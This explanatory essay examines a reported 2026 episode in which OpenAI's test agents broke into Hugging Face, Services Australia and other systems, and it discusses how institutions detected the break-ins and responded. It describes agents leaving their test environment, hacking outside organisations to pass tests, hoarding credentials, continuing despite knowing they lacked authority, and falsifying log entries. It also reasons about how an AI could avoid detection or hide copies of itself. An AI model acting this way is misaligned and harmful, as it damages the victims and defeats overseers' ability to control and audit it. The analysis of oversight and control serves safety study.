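If each break-in has a 5% chance of being detected, an AI that needs 50 of them has about an 8% chance of completing them all undetected. If one discovery leads investigators to the rest, the AI has to evade even its most alert victim. These numbers are invented, and the real chances are not independent, because an AI that can hide from one victim can probably hide from others. The search also depended on OpenAI having kept records of what its agents did. An AI running on stolen computers would leave no such records.

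Later incidents came to light faster. In October Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitored models in training as they worked, and that it had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also promised that the company would notify victims of future incidents before it fully understood what had happened. Notification of the Medicare breach had taken 83 days.

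Institutions also need to stop an agent quickly once they detect a problem. California alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that on 20 September an agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. No court has yet tested these claims, but if they are true, an automatic cut-off of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have removed most of the delay.

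Governments moved more slowly. In August a group of American state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI. They argued that the attack showed the company had failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Australia set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation in September, and its government has considered making companies report such incidents. Dedicated AI safety laws are due to come before its parliament in 2027. The major AI companies also signed a non-binding agreement with the White House on developing AI responsibly.

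California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack, accusing it of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI's spokesman replied in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed break-ins by their own systems.

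### A low bar or a working alarm

People who set the bar low can point out that these agents were not superintelligent and still got past a leading AI company, a well-equipped technology firm and a government agency. OpenAI had built the agents, controlled their computers and knew they were being tested for hacking ability. Yet it learned of the attack from the victim's announcement, and did not know at the time who was responsible. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to become equally capable soon. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last.

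People who think the bar is high can reply that the agents kept none of their gains. One victim noticed within days and went public, which prompted a search that found breaches other organisations had missed. Rival companies checked their own records. Regulators, prosecutors and parliaments in at least two countries then put pressure on OpenAI, the company responsible, and it changed how it worked. The victim, the rivals and the authorities did this without understanding the agents' methods any better than OpenAI did.

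Both sides describe the events correctly, but they use different bars. If the test is security, the agents cleared the institution bar at Services Australia and, for a time, at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The world's response repaired the damage fast enough for this attack. But the agents went from reading Hugging Face's files to holding administrator-level access in about a day, while governments took weeks or months to act. An AI whose plan needed only a few days could have finished before most of the response began.

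### Whether the agents wanted power

Nothing published so far suggests that the agents were trying to take over anything beyond the systems they thought would help them pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). The Medicare agent was looking for figures on medical spending.

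An agent can seek power without being told to. OpenAI found that some agents turned from their own tasks to collecting passwords and access that the group might use later. Others recognised that they had no authority to attack another company, but carried on anyway. Even the aim of getting a good test score was enough to produce this behaviour, though only in unusual conditions. OpenAI later found that giving a model the instructions and tools that ChatGPT uses could make it more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during the same test.

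The agents weren't trying to survive, so we can't infer from their losses how an AI that was trying to survive would have fared. Many of them stopped on 12 July because their runs ended. They had no reason to hide copies of themselves, and no one had to search for copies outside OpenAI's systems. An AI trying to survive might have used its first hours of access very differently.

### Cases that nobody has found

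We know about these incidents because someone detected them, so they probably make defences look better than they are. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 incidents public. These were not 80 successful attacks, and the count may be incomplete. Eighty known cases would imply 160 in total if OpenAI's searches find half of all such events, or 800 if they find a tenth.

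OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Anthropic has searched hundreds of millions of records and found no break-ins at Australian government websites. Both companies could search only the records they had, and nobody can do a similar search of what people have done with open models on their own machines.

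The investigators also had to rely on AI, because the records were far too long for three people to analyse. They gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Around 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified as small experiments. If a future AI falsified its records on a larger scale, and investigators had only related models to help read them, they might not find out what it had done.
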